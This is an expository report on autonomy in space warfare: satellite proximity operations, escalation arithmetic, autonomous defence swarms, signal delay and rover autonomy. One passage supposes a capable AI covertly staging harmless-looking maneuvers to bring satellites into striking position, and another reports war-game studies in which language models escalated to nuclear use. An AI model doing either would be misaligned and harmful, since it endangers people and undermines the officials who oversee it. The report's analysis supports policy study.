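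In October 2026, the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite. Its Finnish-founded owner, ICEYE, has supplied Ukraine with radar images since 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles* reports that most of a group of six Russian satellites had tilted their orbits by about 0.8 degrees in May to match ICEYE-X36's orbit. Tilting an orbit that much with engines alone takes about 106 m/s of delta-v. Cosmos 2612 then drifted slightly away and needed a series of engine burns from September 30 to October 16 to return.

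Nobody outside Russia seems to know exactly how close the Russian satellite came to ICEYE-X36. The space-tracking company LeoLabs estimated about 500 meters, while the news agency AFP put the distance on October 18 at 100 meters, according to The Straits Times' *Russian satellite dangerously nears European spacecraft supporting Ukraine’s military*. Some reports cited in The National Wales' *Russian satellite closes in on US radar asset aiding Ukraine* (2026) say less than 30 meters. Fakti.bg's *Russian satellite came dangerously close to ICEYE-X36* explains that ground trackers have trouble separating two objects that move almost together. An automatic defense that relied on such tracking might be unable to determine whether an intruder had come within 100 meters.

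The approach took more than two weeks, so Russian controllers had time to plan each burn. No public evidence shows that onboard software chose the route here or in the Chinese demonstration.

American maneuvers have also been slow. U.S. Space Command's *U.S., U.K. Demonstrate Partnership During First On-Orbit Operation* describes an operation from September 4 to 12, 2025, in which an American satellite moved in to examine a British one. The Straits Times' *US, China arm for space warfare* reports that a Chinese satellite passed about 83 km below the pair during the operation, and that military space experts told Reuters the American maneuver looked like a signal to Beijing.

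In 2026 the United States held Apollo Maneuvers, its first exercise with live satellites. The exercise covered low, medium and geosynchronous orbits, according to AFCEA's *Space Command Advances Maneuver Warfare During Inaugural Live-Fly Exercise* (2026). *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* (Tingley, 2026) describes spacecraft maneuvering in simulated combat. Space Command has not disclosed which satellites took part. In another exercise that July, a commercial satellite made a real evasive maneuver against a simulated enemy while military operators on three continents watched, according to Air Forces Southern (2026).

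China is working on more automation. The Reuters review in The Straits Times found patent documents for software that could let a satellite work out fuel-saving maneuvers by itself while chasing another spacecraft. A Chinese military university has also advertised a system for managing hundreds of satellites at once. This evidence comes from documents, not flights. China also probably attempted to refuel a satellite in orbit in 2025. A refueled satellite could chase its target harder and for longer, which may matter more than faster software.

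### Shield Space's swarm

Shield Space, a British startup, wants satellites to defend other satellites without human control. Piesing (2026), in *Drone warfare in space*, reports that the company plans swarms of up to 100 cubesats for less than £100 million. A mothership would release the cubesats near valuable satellites, and the cubesats could carry lasers, microwave devices or equipment to physically intercept an attacker.

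None of this has flown. Exame's *Guerra de drones no espaço* (2026) reports that the first test, Broadsword, will use two cubesats. One will approach the other, starting 100 km away and closing to 100 meters, while the company tries four levels of autonomy, from human control to nearly none. The launch is due in the last quarter of 2027. In April, Money.bg's *Проект с участието на българската EnduroSat иска да осигури защита на НАТО* gave the second quarter for that launch and 2028 for the mothership.

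The company's main argument for autonomy is that an enemy would start a war by cutting communications between satellites and the ground. Shield Space (2026) claims that satellites without that link "effectively become useless". This is an exaggeration, because a navigation satellite keeps broadcasting for some time without new commands. But a satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, so without relays its operators could miss an entire attack. Signals take only milliseconds to reach satellites near the Earth, so the case for autonomy there rests on these gaps and on jamming, although far from the Earth the signal delay alone would justify it.

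A cubesat's weapons would have a short range. The beam from a 10-watt laser with a 5 cm lens could be about four times as intense as sunlight at 1 km, enough to blind a camera pointed at the laser. At 10 km it would be only 4% as intense as sunlight. The cubesats would therefore have to stay close to the satellite they guard. At £1 million each, they cost about as much as a Starlink, so using them to guard Starlinks makes little sense. If they worked, five of them might be worth the money to guard a billion-dollar satellite.

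The founders told Piesing that real training data are scarce and that simulations don't reproduce every condition in orbit. This problem is much worse for them than for Djebko and colleagues, who could measure their own satellite, because a swarm would face spacecraft whose capabilities their owners hide.

Ares Shield, a Polish company, has a similar plan. Its module would be attached to a satellite and would detect threats, classify them with AI and disable them with microwaves. The company has a contract worth up to $6 million and expects to deliver in 2028 or 2029, according to *Polish startup Ares Shield hired to protect data center satellites*. Its chief executive says the module could start with jamming or a weak attack to show an intruder that staying isn't worth the risk. The intruder's owner might mistake the warning for the start of a real attack.

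### Where seconds matter

The table estimates how much time a defender has by dividing the distance to the threat by its closing speed. It ignores the curve of the orbits, so the longer times are only rough. The middle column uses the speed of an object that the Russian satellite Cosmos 2543 released in 2020, a speed Tom's Hardware gives as up to 186 m/s.

| Distance when detected | Satellite drifting in at 1 m/s | Projectile at 186 m/s | Object crossing at 10 km/s |
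|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 8 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 km | 2.8 hours | 54 seconds | 1 second |
| 100 km | 28 hours | 9 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 km | 12 days | 90 minutes | 100 seconds |

People have plenty of time while a satellite maneuvers into position. Once it is there and fires, they have almost none.

Whether faster decisions help also depends on the engine. A satellite that starts to dodge moves by

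distance = acceleration × time² / 2

With a 20-newton thruster, a one-ton satellite accelerates at 0.02 m/s² and moves 100 meters in 100 seconds. If a person takes 60 of those seconds to approve the maneuver, the satellite moves only 16 meters. An automatic response is therefore an advantage against debris or an unguided projectile. A Starlink satellite's weak thruster would move it about one meter in 100 seconds, so it would gain nothing from a faster decision.

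Laser beams and jamming signals cover 1,000 km in about three milliseconds, leaving no time to respond before they arrive. A hacker may spend months getting into a network, but a malicious command takes effect as soon as the satellite runs it. Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires* reports that Lieutenant General Rick Zellmann, the deputy head of US Space Command, worries most about cyberattacks and directed energy because either could affect many satellites at once.

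No person can react to such attacks in time, but the quickest defenses harm nobody, so software can use them without permission. A camera can close its shutter, a radio can change frequency, and a computer can reject a suspicious command. Firing back wouldn't undo the damage from a laser or a hacked command, so the decision to fire back can usually wait for a person, unless the attack is still going on.

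A very capable AI might gain more from slow preparation than from fast reactions. It could plan weeks of small, harmless-looking maneuvers that bring a hundred satellites within range of their targets on the same day. A Modern War Institute commentary by Alan Dugger, an Army captain, describes a war game in which the players representing China did something like this with civilian spacecraft, and the American side found no workable response. Faster reactions would not have helped, because the satellites were already in place.

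### From a close approach to a nuclear alarm

Machine-speed escalation in orbit might go as follows:

1. A satellite makes an ambiguous approach to a rival's satellite.
2. Software on the other side responds by dodging or by disabling the intruder.
3. The exchange widens, and one country loses a missile-warning satellite.
4. Its leaders fear that they are about to suffer a nuclear attack.

Satellites already approach one another for unclear reasons. In June 2025 a Russian satellite that had shadowed an American one for years released a smaller craft that moved closer. American officers feared it was a weapon, according to RFE/RL's *Matryoshka Satellites, Robotic Arms*, but it turned out to be for surveillance. DeAnna Burt, then the Space Force's chief operations officer, still thinks such flights are practice for attacks, because an attacker must first learn to reach its target.

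Dodging may provoke a rival to maneuver again. ICEYE's chief executive said his company had moved its satellite in response to earlier Russian maneuvers, and this appeared to trigger more of them, The National Wales reports. That exchange took weeks or months rather than seconds, and people made at least some of the decisions. Automatic dodging would also let a rival use feints to drain a satellite's fuel. If each dodge and return requires a total velocity change of 2 m/s, and the satellite carries enough fuel for 100 m/s, fifty feints would use it all.

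An automatic weapon would be much more dangerous. At the rate given earlier, satellites pass within a kilometer of each other about 1.4 million times a year. If software controlling a weapon monitored all these passes and misclassified one in 100,000 as an attack, it would fire by mistake about 14 times a year. Software that ignored flybys and responded only to satellites matching another's orbit would make far fewer mistakes, but matching an orbit takes long enough for a person to decide whether to fire. There is no public evidence that any country has put such a weapon in orbit.

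The least convincing part is how a fight would spread from there to a missile-warning satellite. The incidents near ICEYE-X36 happened in low orbit, while many warning satellites are in GEO, over 35,000 km away. A fight would not spread that far by itself. Somebody would have to order retaliation, or both sides would need to have armed satellites in GEO already. Hacking could spread the damage faster if several systems shared the same software.

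A warning satellite could also fail for ordinary reasons while a rival's satellite was nearby. If each satellite has a 2% chance of a serious fault each year and rivals make 100 month-long visits a year, the chance that at least one satellite fails during a visit is about 15%. The satellite tracker Marco Langbroek told Tom's Hardware that it would be hard to blame Cosmos 2612 for a failure of ICEYE-X36. If a visiting satellite had done nothing, its owner would also find it hard to prove that.

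How much the loss of one satellite should worry a government depends on how likely that loss would be without an attack:

new odds of an attack = old odds × chance of the loss if an attack is coming / chance of the loss otherwise

Suppose leaders in a crisis think there is a 0.1% chance that a nuclear attack is about to begin. They also think an attacker would blind the satellite first 90% of the time, and that the satellite would fail for some other reason 1% of the time. If they lose the satellite, the chance of an attack rises to about 8%. That is alarming, but well below the 53% at which even the government with exposed weapons in the earlier example would fire first.

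If a second satellite fails and the leaders treat its loss as independent evidence of the same strength, the chance rises to 89%. But if one automatic exchange disabled both satellites, the second loss adds very little evidence, and the chance is still close to 8%. Automation could most plausibly lead to nuclear war if it caused several losses within minutes and frightened officials mistook the losses for a planned attack.

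Ground radars also provide evidence of an attack, though they detect missiles later in flight than warning satellites do. People can recognize a false alarm too, but an automatic launch order would leave them no time to do so. In 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide. He judged that the system was wrong, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

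### Whether automation can buy time

Supporters of automation argue that it gives people more time to think. For example, if a collision is 100 seconds away and software cuts the time needed to sort the tracking data from 80 seconds to 10, an officer has 90 seconds to decide instead of 20. Britain's Borealis system, which combines tracking data from many sources, works on this principle. The UK government's *New space system will better protect UK satellites as new imagery released* quotes the commander of UK Space Command on the need to decide "at machine speed", but he also says the software presents choices to his operators.

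This argument holds for sorting data and for defenses that a rival barely notices, such as closing a shutter. It is weaker when the software's action changes what the rival sees. An automatic jammer may protect a satellite for an hour but also give the rival a reason to attack within minutes. Commanders might also use the time they save to act sooner instead of thinking longer.

Spare satellites are a more reliable way to gain time to decide. An operator with 10,000 satellites can lose one and investigate for a week before choosing a response, while an operator with six in GEO is under much more pressure to respond before losing another.

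### Language models in simulated crises

Fears of machine-speed escalation also draw on experiments in which language models play governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. All five models they tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare and came most often from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

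Those models are long out of date, and the experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and more than 100 national security experts. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed considerably on some individual actions.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He used different rules, so the study isn't a strict replication. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. If this carried over to real crises, such a model would give worse advice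 under time pressure, when officers would most want a quick answer.

These results have almost no bearing on the software on satellites. InnoCube's network can't read a description of a crisis and can only speed up or slow down three wheels. The games' outcomes also depend heavily on how the researchers word the scenario and which actions they offer, and a model may treat a nuclear strike in a game as a move without real victims. The results are more relevant to officials on the ground. Maven already includes a language model, and an officer who has just lost two warning satellites might ask one what the enemy intends.

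### Keep-out distances, hotlines and human approval

Tom's Hardware quotes Aaron Brynildson, a space law professor, as saying that no strict legal limit governs how close satellites may come to each other, although countries generally keep them at least 6 miles (9.7 km) apart. The 186 m/s projectile would cover that distance in about 52 seconds. A 100 km limit would give the defender nine minutes. Such a limit could apply only to satellites that match another's orbit and stay nearby, because ordinary traffic in low orbit would break even a 1 km limit more than a million times a year.

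Such a rule would be easy to monitor but hard to enforce. Trackers saw Cosmos 2612 coming for weeks, but a government would have to say in advance what it would do to an intruder. CSIS urged the United States and Europe to decide how they would respond to a hostile act in orbit and to announce their decision. Announcing a limit also gives rivals an incentive to test it, either by staying just outside it or by crossing it to see whether anyone reacts.

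A hotline call can clear up a strange maneuver that takes two days, but there is no time for one when a shot arrives in three seconds. A useful precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. If a warning satellite failed, a call could keep leaders from assuming an attack, provided they believed the caller. Such arrangements leave out private companies like ICEYE, which have no hotline to the Russian military.

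Requiring human approval for force would do little to weaken a satellite's defenses in most of the situations described here. Software could still dodge, close shutters, switch frequencies and reject commands without approval. The rule would hurt most when a projectile was seconds away and only another weapon could stop it, or when an enemy had jammed the link that approval depended on. To prepare for jamming, commanders could decide in advance, while they had time to think, to let a satellite use force for a few hours against one named intruder, and only if it came within a set distance.

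Countries could not easily check whether others were following the rule. A satellite that waits for permission looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and its owner could change which kind it is by sending new software, just as the Air Force laboratory sent a neural network to a cubesat in orbit.

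## Signal delay and onboard decisions beyond Earth orbit

A rule that people must approve any use of force works only if they can answer in time. Around the Earth, the main obstacles are jamming and gaps in radio coverage. Farther out, distance alone can make the answer too late, because radio signals travel at the speed of light:

one-way delay = distance / 300,000 km/s

Engineers call the time a signal takes to travel between a spacecraft and Earth the light-time delay. An operator responding to an event has to wait through this delay twice, once for the report to reach Earth and once for the command to reach the spacecraft.

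| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEO | 35,800 km | 0.12 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, closest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |

*NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) gives a maximum one-way signal delay of roughly 24 minutes, but Mars would have to be about 430 million km from Earth for a delay that long, farther than it ever gets.

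Spacecraft are often out of contact for much longer than these delays. NASA reaches its distant missions through the Deep Space Network, three groups of large dishes in California, Spain and Australia. Dozens of missions share the dishes, so each gets only certain hours. Data rates are also low. A signal from Mars's average distance arrives about 340,000 times weaker than the same signal from the Moon, so a spacecraft there needs a bigger dish or more power, or has to transmit more slowly.

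The Moon blocks signals from its far side. A spacecraft circling it at an altitude of 100 km loses contact with Earth for about 46 minutes of each two-hour orbit, unless a relay satellite passes its signals on. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands for around two weeks because the Sun's hot gas could garble them. The Perseverance rover stayed parked during one of these periods, according to RobotDyn's *Perseverance*.

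### Remote driving on the Moon and on Mars

A round-trip signal delay of 2.6 seconds makes remote control awkward but rarely impossible. In the 1970s, Soviet operators on Earth drove two Lunokhod rovers on the Moon using pictures the rovers sent back. A rover moving at 10 cm a second travels only 26 cm during the delay. The delay is too long for controlling very fast events, such as the last seconds of a landing.

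Signal delay prevents operators on Earth from controlling a Mars rover in real time. In *AI-planned rover route sheds light on the future of space exploration* (Rose, 2026), engineering professor Sanjay Joshi gives the example of an operator who sees the rover approaching a canyon and presses "Stop". By the time the signal arrives, the rover may be at the bottom of the canyon.

The operators could make the rover stop and wait for approval, but it would cover much less ground. On June 19, 2025, Perseverance drove a one-day record of 411.7 meters in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* reports that the rover can check for hazards up to about 15 meters ahead. If it had stopped every 15 meters to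 wait for a 25-minute round trip, it would have covered a little over 100 meters in the same time, even if a dish on Earth had always been free to receive its signals.

### Deep Space 1 and DART

In May 1999, NASA gave AI software called Remote Agent control of the probe Deep Space 1. The probe was more than 96 million km from Earth, according to NASA, so signals took over five minutes each way. Remote Agent received goals instead of the timed list of commands that most spacecraft followed. One part of the software turned the goals into a schedule, a second carried out the schedule, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of how a healthy spacecraft behaves.

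Remote Agent ran the probe for nearly a day and handled a simulated instrument failure. Then it failed to shut down the ion engine on time, and the team on Earth noticed, according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999). Two parts of the program were each waiting for the other, a fault that had not appeared in ground tests. In a second run on May 21, Remote Agent responded to a simulated stuck thruster by switching to another set, SpaceDaily reports. The program chose the steps and diagnosed the faults, while people chose the goals and wrote the model it used for diagnosis. That model covered the spacecraft but not the program itself, so people had to find the one real failure.

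DART, a NASA spacecraft that deliberately hit an asteroid on September 26, 2022, had a narrower task and could not try again. NASA says DART covered the last 90,000 km at about 22,530 km/h, which takes about four hours. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built DART, expected a round-trip signal delay of 1.5 minutes, long enough for the spacecraft to travel about 560 km.

The delay was only part of the problem, because nobody knew exactly where the target would be. Dimorphos, about 150 meters across, circles a larger asteroid called Didymos. From Earth the two look like a single point, and DART's own camera could not tell them apart until about an hour before impact. At 25,000 km, Dimorphos was two pixels wide. The onboard software first followed Didymos, then picked out the smaller spot beside it and locked on. It kept estimating by how much DART would miss, and fired the thrusters when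 the miss was too large. The sideways speed needed for a correction is

miss distance / time left

Correcting a miss of 1 km takes a velocity change of 0.28 m/s an hour before impact and 8.3 m/s two minutes before impact, so waiting for advice from Earth would have used more of DART's fuel as well as taking time. DART maneuvered for nearly 29 minutes in total.

Navigators on Earth had already put DART on a course that passed within about 4 km of Didymos. They had also chosen the target and the time of the handover, so DART only had to determine which spot was Dimorphos and how to steer into it. A homing missile does much the same thing, but an asteroid is an easier target because it can't dodge or release decoys.

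### How Perseverance drives and plans its day

The Perseverance rover has been making decisions on Mars for years. People on Earth choose a route, mark it with waypoints, and mark zones the rover must not enter. A program called ENav then finds the way between waypoints. According to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), ENav uses a pair of cameras to build a height map of the ground and picks a path the rover can drive, given its shape and wheels.

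*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) says that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. However, the paper's breakdown shows that the rover could steer around obstacles for about 75% of the distance and followed a path from Earth without reacting to the terrain for 23%. The 90% figure probably includes drives on which ENav assessed the ground but could not change the path. A paper quoted by IFLScience says that about 90% of the driving used ENav "to evaluate the terrain".

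ENav accounts for the shape of the ground but not for how well the wheels will grip it. On the climb out of Jezero Crater in 2024, planners expected an easy slope of 15 to 20 degrees, but the rover's wheels slipped so much that many drives stopped early. People then worked out a rockier route with better grip. Chiu and colleagues have trained a model on 45 km of the rover's driving to predict slipping from pictures, but have tested it only on a similar rover on Earth.

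A second program, the Onboard Planner, schedules the rover's activities. The ground team used to fix the time of every activity in advance, which wasted time and energy whenever one finished early (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). Since October 5, 2023, the rover has rescheduled activities by itself. It does this when it wakes up, when an activity fails, or when one ends well before or after its planned time (JPL, 2025). *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports an average of 16 revisions a day. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in scientific productivity. Scientists and engineers still request the activities, and the rover mostly decides when to do them.

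### Language models in mission planning

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 meters along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. The model ran on Earth, where it used slope data and images taken from Mars orbit to mark waypoints that avoided boulders and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that checks over 500,000 variables.

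JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that engineers made minor changes. For example, they adjusted the route where ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the ripples beside a narrow corridor. During the drives, the rover's older software still chose the exact path between waypoints.

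Anthropic says the engineers expect this method to halve the time they spend planning routes. That would allow more drives, but it wouldn't shorten the signal delay. Two drives that experts checked closely also can't show how often the model would make a dangerous mistake without those checks.

Research projects give language models similarly limited jobs. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) turns a plain-language command into a partial plan for approaching another spacecraft, and other programs fill in the waypoints, timing and trajectory. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026), a separate planner chooses the rover's path and the language model explains the choice to people. In both, more specialized algorithms handle the motion, where a small numerical error could wreck the vehicle.

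### Watching the space between Earth and the Moon

Armed forces want to track what moves between Earth and the Moon, partly because a spacecraft could swing far out and return toward satellites in GEO from a direction nobody is watching. The volume inside the Moon's orbit is about 750 times the volume inside GEO. Near the Moon, a spacecraft looks about 115 times fainter to a telescope on Earth than it would in GEO, and its radar echo is about 13,000 times weaker.

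Telescopes find such an object by taking several pictures, in which it appears as a dot moving against the stars. One picture gives a direction but no distance, so analysts need observations from different times or places to work out the path. The Earth and the Moon both pull on the object, which makes small errors grow faster than they do in an ordinary orbit. If it changes its speed by 10 m/s while nobody is watching, it can be 860 km from its expected position a day later. Moonlight can also make it impossible to see, and the Moon can block it from view.

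A camera in space near the Moon avoids some of these problems. In 2022 the Air Force Research Laboratory announced Oracle, an experimental satellite that would search with a wide-angle camera and follow what it found with a more sensitive, narrow-angle one. A planned commercial lunar orbiter from Firefly Aerospace gives a better idea of what onboard processing can do. Zoldi's *Space Is No Longer a Sanctuary* describes how it will analyze pictures of the Moon on a commercial Nvidia processor and send only the useful results. Similar software could pick out a moving dot in an image and send its position.

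Low data rates are the reason for doing this work on board, but an officer on Earth could still decide what to do about the object and reply within a minute. A spacecraft behind the Moon needs a relay satellite to receive that reply, and an enemy who disabled the relay would force the spacecraft to wait or act alone.

### A ten-minute encounter near Mars

No country is known to have armed spacecraft near Mars, but a hypothetical encounter shows how signal delay would affect them. Suppose a group of spacecraft there detects an intruder 3,000 km away, approaching at 5 km/s, while Mars is at its average distance from Earth.

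| Time after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The group sends a report to Earth |
| 10 minutes | The intruder reaches the group |
| 12.5 minutes | The report reaches Earth |
| 17.5 minutes | Officers send an order after five minutes of discussion |
| 30 minutes | The order arrives, with the intruder already 6,000 km past |

Near the Moon, the same order would arrive after about five minutes, with nearly five to spare. To consult Earth from Mars, the group would have to detect the intruder from at least

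closing speed × (2 × one-way delay + decision time)

This is 9,000 km when Mars is at its average distance from Earth and almost 15,000 km when it is farthest away. Better sensors could therefore restore some human control, and so would a slower opponent, such as a satellite that approaches over days. People on Earth cannot intervene in fast encounters, or in anything that happens while the Sun blocks the signal.

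### Rules written in advance

Commanders would have to decide beforehand what such a group may do. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) cites advice from the UN's space office that a human should approve decisions where signals are quick (a "human in the loop"). For deep space, the office advises strong safeguards and a human who supervises and can step in (a "human on the loop"). Brookings thinks this supports authorizing an AI's decisions in advance within set limits, and compares the arrangement to automatic safety systems in nuclear power plants.

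That comparison fits weapons poorly. A plant's safety system can shut down the reactor, and a needless shutdown mostly costs money. Perseverance can also safely stop and wait. A spacecraft under attack might be destroyed while it waits, and might start a war if it fires by mistake. At the average distance between Mars and Earth, its supervisor near Earth would learn of the shot 12 minutes later, too late to step in.

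Rules written in advance also fail in situations nobody expected. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its cameras could not measure how far it had moved, and a safety rule kept stopping its drives. Engineers looked at the terrain, decided it was firm, and let the rover go up to 20 meters between successful measurements. They had time to do this because the rover was parked, whereas an armed spacecraft in a fight would have to keep following the old rule.

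If a spacecraft at Mars reports once a day, a fault can go unnoticed on Earth for almost a day, and the correction then takes another 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. A hacker who took over the onboard computer could hide for longer by sending normal-looking reports. Encrypted links help keep outsiders out but do little once a hacker controls the computer.

Onboard checks catch some errors. In February 2026 Perseverance used a processor with faulty memory to work out its position on a map. According to Maimone and colleagues, the first attempt failed, and the rover accepted the answer only after the next two attempts agreed. Comparing repeated attempts protects against random faults, but a hacker who had changed the program could make it give the same wrong answer every time.

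Orders can also go out of date. In January 1815 British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe. News of a ceasefire on Earth would normally reach Mars within 22 minutes, but the armed spacecraft might fight on for two weeks if the Sun was blocking the signal. Commanders could make permission to attack expire unless they renewed it every day. However, the group would then lose that permission whenever an enemy jammed its signals for a day, and also every 26 months, when the Sun blocks contact.

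The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* goes further by arguing that no single capital could govern across such delays in any ordinary sense. That seems too strong for Mars. European empires ran colonies for centuries when messages took months, although local governors had wide powers. Light-time delay forces a government to delegate combat decisions, but the government can still choose the goals and withhold fuel and spare parts. It would lose much of that control if the distant system could make its own supplies.

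### How slowly a distant force could affect Earth

A spacecraft on a fuel-saving route from Mars takes about eight and a half months to reach Earth, and the planets line up for the trip only every 26 months. A faster ship that averaged 20 km/s would still need more than four months to cover 225 million km. The trip from the Moon takes about three days. Governments that saw a force leave Mars or the Moon would have far more time to respond than they have against a missile launched on Earth.

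A laser beam from Mars would reach Earth fast enough, but it would spread too much on the way. The beam from the one-meter laser in the earlier example, 1.3 meters wide at 550 km, would be about 550 km wide when it arrived and far too weak to damage anything. A hacker on Mars could attack computers on Earth, but would do better working from Earth, without the long signal delay.

Pushing an asteroid toward Earth would be slower still. DART changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimeters a second. A push of that size along an asteroid's path around the Sun would take about 25 years to shift the asteroid by one Earth radius. Larger or repeated pushes would take less time, but astronomers could notice them more easily.

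Distance would protect a hostile base near Mars in the same way. A fleet from Earth might have to wait up to two years for a good launch date and would then need months to get there and stop it, while the base went on building.

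## Robotic factories in orbit and on the Moon

A base near Mars could keep building only if it had a factory, and nobody has one beyond Earth. Every satellite now in orbit came from factories and launch pads on the ground, which a rival can bomb. An actor that made satellites from lunar or asteroid material would no longer depend on those sites.

It would also need less propellant. Leaving the Moon takes about 2.4 km/s of delta-v, while reaching low orbit from the ground takes 9.4 km/s. With the exhaust speed of 3 km/s used earlier, the ratio of starting mass to final mass is e^(2.4/3), or 2.2, compared with 23 from the ground. But cargo bound for low Earth orbit arrives about 3 km/s too fast, and braking with engines raises the ratio to about 6, roughly a quarter of the ratio from the ground.

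### Repair and refueling

Robots already service satellites in GEO. Northrop Grumman, an American defense company, used two tugs to dock with communications satellites three times between 2020 and 2025, according to Soha's *SpaceX phóng tàu vũ trụ robot để sửa chữa vệ tinh*. Each tug stays attached to one satellite for years and steers it. A successor, the Mission Robotic Vehicle, launched on July 21, 2026, with three propulsion pods. The mission required a Falcon 9's full performance, so SpaceX did not recover the booster.

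The new vehicle will use its two robotic arms to attach a pod to each customer's satellite, which should keep the satellite working for about six more years. Military Embedded Systems' *Robotic satellite-servicing vehicle and life-extension spacecraft launched by Northrop Grumman* (2026) adds that the vehicle carries its own refueling port and processors for later AI use. Its electric engines are efficient but produce little thrust. It will need about a year to reach its working position and begin demonstrations, according to DVIDS's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit* (2026), so the arms have not yet serviced anything.

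China has shown similar skills. In January 2022 its Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and moved it to a very different orbit, according to eoPortal's *Shijian-21 Satellite*. Another Chinese spacecraft, Shijian-25, later stayed docked with Shijian-21 for months. China in Space's *Shijian-25 and Shijian-21 Are Going Their Separate Ways in Geostationary Space* infers that Shijian-21 received fuel, based on the long docking and the maneuvers that followed, but China has not confirmed this. A similar spacecraft advertised at a 2021 airshow would have carried about 1,300 kg of propellant for customers, according to China in Space's *Shijian-25 Is Likely Refueling Shijian-21*.

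Servicing makes satellites last longer, but every pod and every kilogram of propellant still comes from Earth.

### Building things in orbit

The International Space Station has had a 3D printer for plastic since 2014 and one for metal since 2024. Both make small parts from material launched from Earth.

*Novel Orbital and Moon Manufacturing, Materials, and Mass-efficient Design*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes a program (NOM4D) that would launch raw materials from Earth and build them into structures in orbit. The program's manager is aiming for structures hundreds of meters or even kilometers in size.

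The largest step so far is ASTRA, a California Institute of Technology experiment that launched on March 30, 2026 in a box of about one cubic meter. A robot took composite tubes and aluminum joints from dispensers and joined them into one section of an antenna frame. The frame needs 11 sections. ASTRA carried two that engineers had built on the ground, and the robot added a third in orbit, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Caltech ASTRA robot assembles a structure in orbit for the first time* (2026). The complete antenna would be 1.4 meters across, but the team had no time to finish it. *A robot just built a structure autonomously in space* (2026) mistakenly gives 1.4 meters as the width of what the robot built.

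Caltech (2026) calls this autonomous assembly. The robot carried out the movements itself, but engineers sent the commands and checked photographs to decide what to try next. They had seven or eight contacts a day of about 15 minutes each, for a total of two hours at most. A robot that could judge its own work could have kept working during the other 22 hours.

DARPA would need about 7,900 sections of this size to build a ring one kilometer across. That many finished tubes would take up a lot of room on a rocket, so a team at the University of Illinois wants to make them in orbit. The team heats a liquid until part of it hardens, and the heat from that reaction hardens the next part. Grainger Engineering's *Building out of this world* gave late June 2026 as the launch date for a space station test that would make a cylinder two feet (61 cm) long. On November 10, Gough (2026) wrote in *Automated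 Assembly in Space is the Future* that the program had not yet used this process in space.

### Data centers in orbit

Companies have much bigger plans for computing in orbit than for manufacturing there. The main attraction is electricity. *Could AI data centers run in space?* (Scripps News) reports Google's claim that solar panels in low orbit get almost constant sunlight and can generate up to eight times as much power as panels on the ground. On Earth, power plants are slow to build and data centers are unpopular. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that two new reactors in Georgia took 15 years and cost $36.8 billion, and that voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centers in November 2026.

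The computers now in orbit are tiny. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched one Nvidia processor and trained a small AI model on it. In October 2026 Google launched a satellite the size of a refrigerator with four of its AI chips, which together have about the computing power of one server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down to cool. Before the launch, Google exposed them to a radiation dose equal to five years in space, and restarting them usually cleared the resulting errors. Google has since ordered a launch from Blue Origin for more satellites, according to *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026).

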